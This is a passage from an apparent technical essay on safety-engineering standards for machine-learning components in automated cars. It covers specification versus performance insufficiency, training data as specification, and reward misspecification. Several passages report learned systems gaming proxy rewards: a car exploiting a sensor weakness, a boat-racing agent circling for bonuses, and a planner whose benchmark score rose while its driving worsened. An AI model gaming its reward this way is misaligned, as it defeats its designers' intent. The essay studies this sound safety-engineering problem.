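|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Systematic fault if the designers meant to cover ice, otherwise outside | Outside, as a matter of nominal performance |
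| ISO 21448 | Specification insufficiency | Performance insufficiency |
| IEC 61508 | Systematic, from the specification | Systematic, from the specification or the design |
| Avizienis and colleagues | Development fault | Development fault, possibly deliberate |
| ARP4754B | Development error for validation to find | Unmet requirement for verification to find |
| ISO 14971 | Hazard in normal use | Hazard in normal use |
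| UL 4600 | Gap in the safety case | Gap in the safety case |

Under IEC 61508, the 2004 taxonomy and ARP4754B, a specification insufficiency is a requirements error. ISO 21448 adds a method for finding such errors on open roads. Performance insufficiency has no equally close equivalent in the other three, because they usually trace an equipment limit to whoever specified or chose the equipment.

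### The incidents in "Out of Control"

HSE's *Out of control* (2003), a booklet first published in 1995, analyses 34 incidents in which control systems went wrong. FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe* reports that inadequate specification was the primary cause in 44 per cent, changes after commissioning in 20 per cent, design and implementation in 15 per cent, operation and maintenance in 15 per cent, and installation and commissioning in 6 per cent. These shares correspond to 15, 7, 5, 5 and 2 incidents.

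The analysts gave each incident one primary cause and sorted the causes by the phase of the system's life in which they arose. Specification was the largest group, with 15 of the 34 incidents. Brazendale warned that the sample was too small for statistically significant results. Even if it had been a random sample of all such incidents, the true share for specification could be between about 29 and 61 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Brazendale nevertheless wrote that "most" control system failures may have their root cause in the specification, although fewer than half of these incidents did. He also cited software studies that supported the same conclusion. HSE left the incident analysis unchanged in the 2003 edition, so the figures describe control systems from 1995 or earlier.

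The 44 per cent is also not the share of specification insufficiencies in ISO's sense. According to Brazendale, some specifications were inadequate because nobody had analysed the plant's hazards thoroughly enough, and others because nobody had assessed what a critical failure of the control system meant for the specification. In a car, a missing response to a failure falls under ISO 26262. The study also had no category for capability limits, so a sensor that was too weak for its task would have counted under specification or design.

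HSE planned a successor study with more incidents and a classification that matched IEC 61508. Bowell, Cleland and Emmet (2002) described the project in *Learning from incidents involving electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems*. They expected that an engineer and a usability expert might attribute the same incident to different causes, and that both views might be equally valid. The earlier study covered only 34 incidents, so a few such disagreements would noticeably change its percentages.

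Brazendale concluded that if the specification is wrong, no amount of testing at the end will find the problem. That is true of verification, but not of the on-road validation that ISO 21448 depends on.

### What depends on the border

When engineers at a car company find a dangerous requirement, their next steps depend on whether they classify it as a fault or a specification insufficiency. For faults, *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) explains that a hazard's integrity level passes to the safety goal and then to every requirement derived from it, and sets how rigorous the engineers' methods must be. For handling software errors at level C, for example, the standard highly recommends graceful degradation, in which the system continues with reduced functions. At level D, it also highly recommends independent parallel redundancy.

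ISO 21448 has acceptance criteria and validation targets instead of integrity levels. When a car fails to brake for a pedestrian, its engineers may therefore have to build in redundancy if they attribute the failure to a fault, but complete a long endurance run if they attribute it to an insufficiency.

An integrity level would do little to remedy a wrong requirement. In Brazendale's account of IEC 61508, the integrity level of a protection system expresses the probability that it fails to perform its design function when needed. Ladkin and Sieker quote the software engineer Michael Jackson's example of a program that opens valve V when it should have opened valve W. If the specification names valve V, a system with the highest integrity level will very probably open the wrong valve.

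The border also affects who must fix the problem. Ladkin and Sieker treat the analysts who set the safety requirements as the software developers' customer. Developers must correct code that departs from the requirements, but only the analysts can correct the requirements. They also report that Martyn Thomas, founder of the software company Praxis, sees the real-world sufficiency of the specified properties as an issue for the system's owner, operator or regulator. In the car industry, a supplier whose camera detects pedestrians at 40 metres, as ordered, can argue that the carmaker should pay for any change needed for icy roads. The carmaker may reply that the supplier should have known what the camera was for.

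### Applying ISO 26262 to machine learning in 2017

Salay and colleagues examined the 2011 edition of ISO 26262, before ISO had published any version of ISO 21448. They asked where the standard would have to treat a learned component differently from other software, and found problems in five areas: hazards, faults, training sets, the use of learning for a whole system, and the required software techniques.

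Drivers can grow complacent when automation seems more capable than it is. This is a new kind of hazard in which nothing malfunctions, so Salay and colleagues recommended a broader definition of hazard. ISO made a similar change in ISO 21448, where it replaced "malfunctioning" with "hazardous" in the definition, but the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 kept "malfunctioning".

Salay and colleagues also considered a car that learns from rewards and loses points for driving too close to other cars. It might exploit a weakness in its sensors so that it no longer registers how close it is. They traced this to a fault in the reward function and concluded that it fitted the existing guidelines of ISO 26262. That follows if faults are judged against design intent, because the designers wanted the car to keep its distance. As with the mistyped gap, someone today could equally call the reward an insufficient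 specification, since the car did what the reward encouraged.

Salay and colleagues counted defects in the training set as faults under ISO 26262 too. ISO 21448 now covers the insufficiencies of AI-based algorithms, so a shortage of low-sun images in a dataset could have moved from the scope of ISO 26262 to that of ISO 21448.

The software part of ISO 26262 specified 75 techniques, of which 34 applied to individual software units. About 40 per cent of the unit techniques made no sense for a learned component. For example, a rule against using one variable name for several purposes has no counterpart in a trained network. Other techniques, such as testing at boundary values, carried over directly, and some, such as walking through the code with colleagues, needed adapting. Salay and colleagues proposed that the standard should state the purpose of each technique instead of its details. They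 also advised against encouraging the use of a single network to steer directly from raw sensor data, because ISO 26262 relies on a stable division into components. A follow-up, *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018), adapted each requirement in the software part for supervised learning and proposed additions to fill gaps. ISO later addressed AI in road vehicles in a separate document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024).

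ISO 26262 assumes that engineers specify a component's behaviour fully and can verify each stage of development against the one before. A training set used in place of a specification is necessarily incomplete, and training does not verify anything, because it fits the model to the set from the outset. Salay and colleagues thought that engineers could state a high-level requirement such as "identify pedestrians" completely and specify carefully what data to collect, but they doubted that anyone could write down what a pedestrian is. They suggested relaxing the demand for a complete specification in such cases and using partial ones where possible, such as a rule that a pedestrian is less than 9 feet tall.

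## What counts as the specification of a learned component

To tell a specification insufficiency from a performance insufficiency, an engineer must compare the component with its specification. A detector trained on data has at least four candidates for that specification: the written requirement, the labeled dataset, the training objective, and the score the detector must reach before release. When these disagree, the type of insufficiency depends on which one the engineer uses.

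### From intent to behaviour on the road

ISO's example of a specification gap is a car that cannot handle an uncommon road sign. This example becomes harder to classify when a trained network reads the signs. Suppose roadworks have closed one lane of a country road, and a worker directs traffic with a board on a pole, which has "STOP" on its red side and "GO" on its green side. An automated car approaches the red side, fails to register it and drives on into oncoming traffic.

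Intent means the behaviour that designers, users and the public would accept as safe, whether or not anyone wrote it down. Here, all of them would want the car to stop. There are several steps between that intent and what the car did, and the board can get lost at any of them.

The engineers first turn the intent into a written requirement, such as "detect every sign that requires the car to stop, from at least 40 metres away". This leaves open whether a board in a worker's hand is a sign. Adding a definition only moves the problem to the wording of the definition, as Delseny and colleagues show with pedestrians. A dictionary defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot, which leaves out people in wheelchairs. "Person" is closer to the intent, but the dictionary defines it as "human", which needs a definition too, and so on without end. Delseny and colleagues concede that the wheelchair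 case may be simply an invalid requirement, and that any definition outside mathematics has this weakness. They think it matters more for machine learning because a concept such as "human" is far removed from the image the system receives.

The dataset is the next candidate for the specification. Suppose the team picks 200,000 images at random from its recordings, each showing one sign, and one in 100,000 signs on the road is a stop board. The dataset will then contain two boards on average, with a 14 per cent chance of containing none. Delseny and colleagues consider a representative dataset necessary for a complete specification, but even a perfectly representative sample contains almost no examples of rare signs. They also point out that nobody can show that a sample is representative without knowing the distribution it came from. Even if the images include the board, labellers whose guide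 describes signs as plates on posts will put a box around the worker and leave the board unmarked.

The training objective can give the board even less weight. If the loss is 1 for a missed sign and 0 for a detected one, missing both boards raises the average loss by one part in 100,000.

Training then produces a model with the three kinds of error described earlier. Training can also add behaviour that nobody asked for. According to Delseny and colleagues, identifying such additions, assessing their effect on safety and deciding which to accept is an open challenge.

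Before release, the team tests the model on 20,000 signs and requires it to get 99 per cent right, which allows 200 misses. At the same odds, the test set has only an 18 per cent chance of containing any stop board, so the model can pass even if it misses every stop board.

Other software acts on the detector's output. *Mind the Gaps* (Burton, Habli and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a network that puts the probability that an object is a pedestrian at 83 per cent in one video frame. In the next frame, which looks the same to a person, it puts the probability that the object is human at 26 per cent and that it is a road sign at 67 per cent. Whether the car brakes depends on how the planning software handles such jumps. Roads also change after the detector is released, as new vehicles appear and people adapt to automated cars.

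Alexander (2018), in *AI and safety*, a message to a system safety mailing list, uses two terms from the AI company DeepMind for the ends of this chain. The "ideal" specification is what people wanted, and the "revealed" specification is what the behaviour shows. He adds that the two can diverge in any system, with or without software. The main difference with a learned component is that more of the chain consists of things other than documents.

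### The four candidates

Safety engineers would normally treat the written requirement as the specification. The aviation guideline that Delseny and colleagues cite defines a specification as "a collection of requirements" that define a system's functions and attributes. People can read and debate it before anyone trains a model. But a requirement on the whole car may never be translated into a form that is usable for the detector. *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection* considers a requirement to identify all stop signs in a city in time for a comfortable stop. Engineers have to convert this into requirements on data coverage, robustness and accuracy, and the paper reports that few discussions of the conversion trace the result back to the system's safety requirements in a justifiable way. Because the requirement covers all stop signs and no detector finds them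 all, every miss breaches it and counts as a performance insufficiency.

The dataset and its labels define the right answer for every image they include, even when nobody could describe that answer in words. According to Delseny and colleagues, data may sometimes be the only way to specify a function. If the data is the specification, a labelling mistake is a mistake in the specification, and a detector that correctly reports an unlabelled stop board deviates from it. Written requirements contain mistakes too. The greater weakness is that a dataset covers only the images in it. Someone has to judge whether each new image is similar enough to a labelled one to count as covered.

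The training objective is the formula that the training program optimises. Where a system learns from rewards there are no labels, so the reward is the strongest candidate for the specification. But a loss only ranks models and has no pass mark. An engineer could take compliance to mean a loss of zero or the lowest loss that the network can reach. If the network is too small to fit everything, the lowest average loss may come from misclassifying the two stop boards in order to classify a few hundred ordinary signs correctly. A badly chosen loss or reward can also favour the wrong behaviour outright.

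The acceptance metric with its threshold looks most like a contract, and a carmaker could write it into an agreement with a supplier. It tolerates some misses by design, so a detector can meet it and still miss every stop board. If the detector meets its threshold, any dangerous miss after release counts as a specification insufficiency. *Risk Management Core* makes a related point about scenario catalogues, the lists of traffic situations that engineers use to assess a car. The assumptions needed to write such a catalogue are a source of risk from specification insufficiencies, and a test set based on the catalogue inherits those assumptions.

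The table applies the earlier test of whether the hazard would have remained if the component had met its specification perfectly. It covers the case where the dataset contains two stop boards, the board in the accident looks much like them, and the detector passed its acceptance test with 99.4 per cent.

| Candidate | Labellers left the boards unmarked | Labellers marked the boards as stop signs |
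|---|---|---|
| Written requirement ("every sign that requires the car to stop") | Performance | Performance |
| Dataset and labels | Specification | Performance |
| Training objective | Specification | Performance if compliance means zero loss; possibly specification if it means the lowest loss the network can reach |
| Acceptance metric (99 per cent) | Specification | Specification |

The detector misses the same board in every cell. Editing the requirement would also change the first row. If the engineers had listed signs from the highway code and left out the stop board, both entries in that row would be "specification", which matches ISO's classification of its uncommon sign.

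### The case for "no specification"

One way out is to deny that a learned component has a specification at all. itemis' *SOTIF (Safety of the Intended Functionality, ISO 21448)*, a vendor's glossary entry, takes nearly this position: machine-learning functions have no specification "in the classical sense", so their weaknesses are "inherent performance limits". In full, the argument would run as follows:

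1. A specification is a set of criteria, fixed before implementation, that settles which outputs are correct.
2. Engineers use machine learning where they cannot write such criteria. If they could list what makes an image show a stop sign, they could program the list.
3. A component without such criteria has no specification, so no inadequate specification can contribute to a hazard.
4. The component still has limits, and ISO's definition of a performance insufficiency does not mention a requirement.
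5. Its dangerous failures are therefore performance insufficiencies.

*Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) supports the claim about how engineers work. It says that a developer of ordinary software defines an algorithm from a specification, whereas a developer of a neural network defines an architecture that learns its own connections. It gives a misclassification by an object detector as an example of a functional insufficiency. It does not say which kind of insufficiency this is, but it was based on ISO's provisional 2019 document, whose introduction gave only performance limitations as an example. ISO comes close to the conclusion when it attributes a car's mistaking a highway sign for a vehicle to a performance insufficiency such as misclassification.

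The argument wrongly concludes that a component without complete criteria has no specification. ISO includes incomplete specifications in its definition, and a note adds derived requirements. For the sign detector, these could include a minimum number of images for each type of sign, the labelling guide, the 99 per cent threshold, and the assumption built into the planning software that the detector will report a stop sign within a set number of frames. A detector with such requirements has a specification, though it may be a poor one.

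Under this argument, teams could also avoid specification insufficiencies by writing less. Suppose two teams train identical detectors, one with a written labelling guide that leaves out hand-held boards and the other with no guide. Only the first team could have a specification insufficiency, although the second has been more careless.

It can still be correct to call the missed board a performance insufficiency, because ISO's categories overlap. But the argument doesn't establish that it is only a performance insufficiency.

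### The case for data and objective as the specification

The opposite view starts from what the training program receives:

1. The specification of a component is whatever its builder works from in deciding how it should behave.
2. A training program works from data, labels and an objective. The written requirement is not among its inputs.
3. The data, labels and objective are therefore the specification.
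4. Trained networks usually match their training data closely.
5. A network that matches its data and still behaves dangerously has met its specification, so the specification was inadequate.
6. Most dangerous failures are therefore specification insufficiencies.

The first half of this has respectable support. Delseny and colleagues write that engineers must treat the dataset "as a part of the system specification" and hold it to the same standards of correctness, completeness and consistency. *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles* (2021) says that a perception component should detect all the elements that affect control decisions and no others, and that the training data "forms an implicit specification" of this. The message that Alexander was answering described a "Monkey's Paw" problem, in which people get what they specify, which is not what they want.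 That description works only if what they gave the machine counts as the specification. None of these sources sorts failures into ISO's two categories.

ISO's note on derived requirements supports this argument less than it seems to. A requirement that the dataset contain 5,000 images of stop boards is a derived requirement, but the images themselves are something the team produces, and they may not meet it. If the team required 5,000 images and collected two, the dataset was inadequate even though the specification was adequate. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* makes the same distinction. It accepts that specifications will be incomplete and compensates by asking engineers to check how well their dataset requirements and any formal constraints on behaviour together cover the task.

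It is also doubtful that a network that matches its data thereby meets its specification. Two networks can agree on every training image and differ on a new one, so a dangerous output on the new image may be consistent with the data without being required by them. One reply is that the data were then an incomplete specification, which ISO counts as a specification insufficiency. But no finite set of images covers every scene, so this reply makes nearly every failure in a new scene a specification insufficiency by default. An investigator would learn from the label only that the scene was new. Performance insufficiencies would be limited to cases such as a network too small to fit its training images.

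A reading between the two fits ISO's note better. It takes the specification to be the written requirement and everything engineers derived from it, including requirements on the data, labels, loss and acceptance score. The dataset and trained model are stages in implementing that specification. The missed stop board is a specification insufficiency if the labelling guide excluded such boards or nobody required images of them. It is a performance insufficiency if the requirements covered the board and the team met them, but the detector still missed it. Collecting two images instead of 5,000 fits neither category well and looks more like an ordinary systematic fault.

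This keeps both categories in use, but it depends on records that teams may not have. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (2023) reports interviews with 19 practitioners at five companies, who had difficulty specifying requirements at the start and often relied instead on scenarios and descriptions of the operational design domain. They also had trouble specifying data and annotations, breaking down and tracing requirements, and quantifying quality. Interviews at five companies cannot show how common these problems are across the industry, but where they occur, an investigator may find no settled answer to what the labelling guide required.

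### The semantic gap

Several researchers have tried to supply the missing specification or to reduce the need for one. Burton and colleagues call the difference between intended and specified functionality the semantic gap, and trace it to three causes. The surroundings are too complex and changeable to describe in full. The system is itself complex, with technical limits and behaviour that may change over time. The system also takes over decisions that used to rely on human interpretation and ethical judgement. The stop board illustrates this last cause, because a human driver who has never seen one still understands what the worker wants, and nobody had to specify it until the system replaced the driver.

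A network can learn functions that nobody can write as if-then rules, so engineers no longer have to specify the behaviour. Burton and colleagues argue that engineers must instead demonstrate that the learned behaviour meets the intent, which still requires some statement of that intent.

The remedies that Burton and colleagues describe mostly make the task smaller. A manufacturer can restrict a function to certain stretches of motorway, in limited weather and without overtaking, or to a mapped part of a city. This makes the function less useful. It can also confine machine learning to narrow tasks and check the results with parallel sensors, which adds components. Restrictions also create new perception tasks. If the manufacturer excludes roadworks, the car has to recognise them to avoid them, and the practitioners in the 2023 interviews said they had difficulty detecting when a car leaves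 its operational design domain.

### Partial specifications and human vision

Engineers who cannot define a stop sign can still state some conditions that any correct answer must meet. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* defines a partial specification as a constraint, in a formal language, that all input-output pairs of a function must satisfy. Unlike a dataset, it can cover infinitely many inputs. Salay and Czarnecki (2019) returned to the idea the following year in *Improving ML Safety with Partial Specifications*.

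Engineers can use a constraint, such as that no road sign is more than five metres wide at its estimated distance, to improve the datasets, for instance by finding labels that break it. They can also use it to guide their choice of model and to verify the trained model. Software in the car can use the same constraint to check each output while the car is driving.

Other constraints relate several inputs to each other. *Specifying and Testing k-Safety Properties for Machine-Learning Models* (2022) presents Nomos, a language for writing them. A Nomos specification has a precondition on the inputs, code that runs the model one or more times, and a postcondition on the results. Here k is the number of input-output pairs involved, which is two in several of the paper's examples and 20 in one based on landing a spacecraft. A simple constraint of this kind is that if two frames are nearly identical,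 the model's probabilities must be nearly equal. The flickering pedestrian in *Mind the Gaps* would violate this constraint, which can be written without defining a pedestrian. But a detector that never reports anything satisfies it, so constraints like these can expose some wrong behaviour without establishing that the rest is right.

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) proposes reliability requirements for machine vision that use human sight as the reference. This provides a standard without a definition, because people can recognise a stop sign in a picture even if they can't say how. In the low-sun case, an engineer could show people the washed-out images. If they could still see the pedestrian, the detector failed the requirement, which points to a performance insufficiency. If they couldn't, the detector met the requirement, and the specification needed something more,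 such as an instruction to slow down in glare. Human sight is a weak standard for radar in fog, where people see poorly. Seeing the stop board is also only part of the task, since the car must treat it as an instruction.

Henriksson and colleagues propose a different kind of derived requirement, that the car include a "supervisor", software that rejects inputs unlike the training data. If the dataset is part of the specification, a supervisor rejects inputs that the specification doesn't cover. They tested three supervisors on four image classifiers trained on a set of small pictures in ten classes. To catch 95 per cent of pictures from an unfamiliar collection of everyday images, the supervisors also had to reject between 46 and 72 per cent of familiar ones. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of house numbers, one network's supervisors rejected only 10 to 13 per cent of familiar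 pictures. When they were random noise, another network's supervisors had to reject at least 97 per cent of familiar pictures to catch 95 per cent of the noise. The pictures didn't come from car cameras, so the figures don't transfer directly, but they suggest that recognising an input as unfamiliar can be as hard as classifying it.

### Recent work on perception and end-to-end driving

Much of the later work concerns how to get from the car's requirements to the component's. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) observed in *The missing link* that developers state safety requirements for the whole driving system and performance requirements for the perception unit, without an argument connecting the two. They proposed a template for that argument and applied it in a detailed case study. In the sign example, the argument would have to show why detecting 99 per cent of signs is enough to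 keep the car from running into oncoming traffic. The obvious objection would be that the missed signs could include a rare one with severe consequences if missed.

The problem remained open in 2025. The survey *Specifying Safety Requirements for Machine Learning Components in Autonomous Systems* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti and Hawkins, 2025) warns that traditional approaches to safety requirements may not suit machine learning, because it is driven by data. *A Case Study on defining traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements* (Shahbeigi Roudposhti, Hawkins and Burton, 2025) describes systematically specifying traceable requirements as one of the most significant challenges in assuring machine learning components, and works through an automotive perception example.

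The specification may also be spread over several companies. *Requirements Representations in Machine Learning-Based Automotive Perception Systems Development for Multi-party Collaboration* (2025) examines how firms represent requirements when they develop perception systems together, and their need for a shared language. If one firm writes the requirement, another labels the images and a third trains the network, each may regard a different candidate as the specification. Requirements can also change during development, so an investigator must find out which version applied when the team collected its data.

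End-to-end driving models use one network to turn sensor data directly into a path or into steering and braking, so they have no separate sign detector to which engineers could attach a 40-metre requirement. The written requirements apply to the car as a whole. The training examples are typically recordings of human driving, and the objective measures how far the network's driving departs from them. A recording of a driver waiting at a stop board does not show whether the driver was reacting to the board, the worker or the car in front. The data is therefore even harder to relate to the written requirement than it is for a detector, and engineers have fewer points at which they can compare the network with a derived requirement.

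Engineers can still specify constraints on the car's behaviour. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) ranks approaches to safety specification by how much safety they would provide if they worked. At level 0 there is no specification. At level 3 people write specifications by hand for a few properties that are fairly easy to formalise, and at level 6 they put substantial effort into writing them for comprehensive safety. According to the paper, handwritten specifications are routine in the design of automated controllers but become harder to write as systems work in more open-ended settings. A rule that the car must not enter a lane in which another vehicle is approaching would belong at about level 3. It would have prevented the collision at the roadworks without mentioning signs, provided the car detected the oncoming traffic.

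## When the training objective is the wrong one

A learned component can do well on its training objective and still behave dangerously if the objective rewards something other than what the designers wanted. In a well-known case, a program learning a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect bonus items and never finished the course. It had no fault, and a better learning algorithm would probably have collected the items faster. If a car goes wrong in this way, an engineer could blame either the objective, as a bad specification, or the planner, for failing to meet a sound requirement.

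### Reward misspecification and reward hacking

A reward function is misspecified when it ranks some behaviours differently from the way its designers would. Training a system on such a function can lead to reward hacking. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) describes this as poor performance on the true reward that results from optimising an imperfect proxy reward. A misspecified reward may do no harm for a long time if training never reaches the behaviours it ranks wrongly.

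Their formal definition compares two reward functions. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation, possibly with some randomness. Let J₁(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total it can expect under the proxy. The two rewards are hackable, for a given environment and set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

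J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

π then scores higher on the proxy reward, although π′ scores higher on the true reward. If the set contains no such pair, the rewards are unhackable, and no increase in the proxy reward can lower the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a cleaning robot whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen equally. If the robot earns one point each for cleaning the attic and the bedroom but none for the kitchen, the proxy is incomplete but unhackable, because no plan that scores higher on it is worse for the owner. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the proxy is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning only the other two rooms scores 0, even though the owner would prefer the two rooms.

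Very few proxies are unhackable when the system can choose any policy, including random ones. Skalse and colleagues prove that, in this case, two rewards are unhackable only if they order all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's total reward is linear in how often it takes each action in each state. Similarly, if two tilted planes lie over the same map, some step leads up one and down the other unless they slope in exactly the same direction or one is flat.

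Hackability therefore cannot be the test for an insufficient specification under ISO 21448, since nearly every training reward would count as insufficient. Skalse and colleagues say their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts behaviours that training is unlikely to find. ISO's definition also requires a contribution to hazardous behaviour.

*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition of reward hacking by Laidlaw and colleagues. It applies only to proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse on the true reward than the reference policy. With careful human drivers as the reference, a proxy would be hackable if maximising it produced a car that drives worse than they do.

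### Rewards published for automated driving

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications on driving policies trained by reinforcement learning and examines ten in depth, usually with help from the original researchers. The reviewed work was academic, much of it done in simulators, so the results do not describe cars on sale.

Knox, Allievi and Banzhaf developed eight sanity checks that engineers can apply to a reward function. In the journal version (2023), they also reported how ten reward functions did on the check for missing attributes.

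| Check | Sign of a problem | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe reward shaping | The reward encourages a way of driving instead of measuring outcomes | 13 of 19 publications used shaping, and 2 more arguably did |
| Preference order | The reward ranks two trips differently from people | 7 of 9 preferred a crash halfway to staying parked |
| Risk tolerance | The reward accepts more crashes than people would | None of 9 required safer driving than that of a drunk teenager |
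| Learnable loopholes | The system learns bad behaviour that the reward encourages | No blatant case, one subtle one |
| Missing attributes | The reward ignores something that matters | All 10 lacked at least one attribute |
| Redundant attributes | The reward counts one outcome twice | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Researchers adjust the reward until the system drives well | All 8 whose researchers described their process |
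| Incomplete description | The publication omits part of the problem | 9 of 10 |

Researchers use reward shaping to speed up learning. Reaching a destination may take minutes, so they add small rewards along the way for behaviour that usually goes with good driving, such as staying in the centre of the lane. These rewards can also discourage safe driving. A penalty for changing lanes, for example, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Some shaping methods provably leave the best policies unchanged, but Knox and colleagues found no discussion of such a guarantee for any of the eight shaped rewards they studied in depth.

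The preference check found the most obvious errors. The reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, gives one point for each metre of progress and subtracts 0.00002 points for a collision that causes total damage. Knox and colleagues calculated that a car that crashes halfway through a one-kilometre drive scores 501 points, while a parked car scores 0. One of the seven reward functions that scored the crash above the parked car was for a racing game, where real-world safety standards do not apply.

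### How many crashes a reward accepts

A reward can rank a crash below staying parked and still be too lenient, because a car may crash only on some of its trips. Suppose, with invented figures, that a completed 10 km trip earns 10 points, a crash costs 100 and standing still earns 0. If the probability of a crash on each trip is q, the expected score per trip is

10 × (1 − q) − 100 × q = 10 − 110q.

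This is positive until q reaches 10/110, or one crash in eleven trips. Driving therefore earns more reward than standing still unless the car crashes more often than about once every 110 km. Knox and colleagues assume that a crash happens halfway through a trip, which would make the figure 105 km.

For comparison, they estimated police-reported crash rates for American drivers. Their figures imply about one crash per 75,000 km for drivers aged 16 to 17, the age group with the most crashes per kilometre, and one per 2,000 km when those drivers are legally drunk. A car could crash about 700 times as often as a sober teenager and still be acceptable under the invented reward, though the real gap would be smaller if police reports miss minor crashes. The penalty would have to rise from 100 points to about 75,000 for the acceptable crash rate to match the teenager's.

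Under the strictest of the nine published rewards, a car that crashed once per 1.02 km scored as well as one that stood still. The reward was designed for driving through crowds on routes of about 40 metres, and it penalised a crash at v metres per second by 1,000 × (v² + 0.5) points, or about 2,300 points at the car's average speed. It also deducted points for time, so a car that stood still until the time limit lost 120 points, while a successful drive lost 31. Compared with standing still, each success therefore gained 89 points and each crash lost about 2,220. Twenty-five successful drives, covering a kilometre in total, were enough to make up for one crash.

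If the crash penalty is large, a car that still drives badly early in training may learn that the best policy is never to move. Knox and colleagues reply that engineers can start from a better policy, or begin with a small crash penalty and raise it to its true value as the driving improves.

### Imitating recorded drivers

Engineers can avoid writing a reward by training a network to copy human drivers. The loss then has the same form as the pedestrian detector's, with the drivers' recorded actions in place of the labels. It has no term for collisions, and the recordings do not show why a driver acted, as with the driver waiting at the stop board.

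de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, illustrate the problem with a network that sees both the road and the dashboard. A light on the dashboard comes on whenever the driver brakes. The network can achieve a low loss by braking when the light is on, but once it drives the car itself, the light stays off until it brakes. It therefore fails to brake for a pedestrian. A network that cannot see the dashboard has to use the road and drives well. Causal confusion is this mistake of treating something that merely accompanies an expert's action as its cause.

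They also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in a realistic video game. A network that received the car's past positions predicted held-out recordings better than one that did not. But when the two networks drove, the one given past positions scored about half as well on distance (145 against 269) and needed more than twice as many interventions (2.94 against 1.30). It also had more collisions on average, but these varied widely.

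*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) describes a widespread form of the problem, in which the network repeats the previous action. In *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019), Codevilla, López and colleagues found a related "inertia problem" in the CARLA simulator. In recordings, a stationary car is nearly always still stationary a moment later. Their networks learned to associate low speed with not accelerating, so they stopped too often and sometimes failed to set off again.

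Codevilla and colleagues trained networks on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving by a programmed expert, and found that the share of trips that failed through inertia rose with the amount of data. In most scenarios, 10 hours gave the best results. In a new town with new weather, their best design completed 90 per cent of trips without a collision on empty roads, but only 24 per cent in dense traffic. Training the network to also predict the car's speed from the image reduced the inertia problem but did not eliminate it.

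These networks were small by current standards, but the problem persists. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) adapted a publicly released planner to a new vehicle by training it on recordings of human driving. One of its inputs was the car's current acceleration, which shows whether the driver has already begun to brake. The planner slowed down in response to this reading instead of the scene. They confirmed this by changing only the acceleration reading while keeping the camera images fixed. They then removed the reading from half the training examples and added noise to it in the rest.

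### Driving scores used as rewards

Engineers now often combine the two methods, first training a planner on recordings and then improving it with a reward. A convenient reward is the score that a driving benchmark uses to compare planners. Zhu and colleagues tried this with the released planner. Its benchmark score rose from 0.698 to 0.809, but when it controlled a simulated car, its success rate fell from 82.2 to 78.1 per cent and its collision rate rose from 4.4 to 12.2 per cent. The comparison covers both stages of training, so it is unclear from these figures alone how much of the decline came from the reward.

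The researchers traced a mismatch to how the score works. At each step, the planner proposes a path for the next few seconds, but the car follows only the beginning before the planner proposes another. The score covers the whole path and is insensitive to a small speed error at the beginning. The car repeats that error at every step, so it accumulates.

Zhu and colleagues replaced the reward with one that scores the result of several of these steps in a row, and added a term that favours the speed changes human drivers make. The success rate rose to 95.2 per cent. This is one preprint, and its test environment was based on 13.2 km of city driving, with camera images generated by a video model. Still, under the original reward the planner's score improved while its driving got worse, which matches the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition if successful driving stands in for the true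 reward.

*Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two weaknesses in another benchmark score, which compares a planned path with up to three paths rated by humans. The score checks the car's position only at 3 and 5 seconds, so the path can drift in between. It also uses whichever rated path gives the best result, so a planner can specialise in the easiest one to match. For training, the paper adds checks at 1, 2 and 4 seconds and combines the rated paths using fixed weights. It still reports results with the original score because that is the benchmark's standard measure.

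### Which category fits

The specification was insufficient by the test derived from ISO's definitions, because meeting it would not remove the hazard. For a planner that could not get its crash risk below one in twenty per trip, driving would still earn an expected 4.5 points under the invented reward, more than standing still would. Even a planner that maximised this reward perfectly would therefore set off.

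The effect of better technology supports this view. Replacing a short-range radar with a longer-range one reduces the hazard, but a better optimiser can make a bad objective more dangerous. Skalse and colleagues cite experiments in which the proxy and the true reward rose together, then the true reward suddenly collapsed while the proxy kept rising. In one set of experiments with deliberately imperfect proxies, reward hacking occurred in five of nine settings.

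The argument for calling a wrong reward a performance insufficiency is that the written requirement is sound. It might say, for instance, that the car must carry passengers to their destination and crash no more often than a careful human driver. The engineers chose the reward, like the size of the network and the length of training, to produce a planner that met this requirement. Those choices produced a planner that fell short, and one that met the requirement would not have had the hazard. Skalse and colleagues lend this view some support by suggesting that learned rewards be treated as aids to training instead of specifications to optimise.

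The two sides can agree on every fact about the planner and still disagree about whether the training objective is part of the specification or part of the design. ISO does not settle this, although the earlier comparison of four candidates for the specification suggests a partial answer. If engineers write down that one crash must outweigh 100 points of progress, that is a derived requirement and therefore part of the specification. If they instead write 75,000 but a programmer types 100, the error is an ordinary systematic fault.

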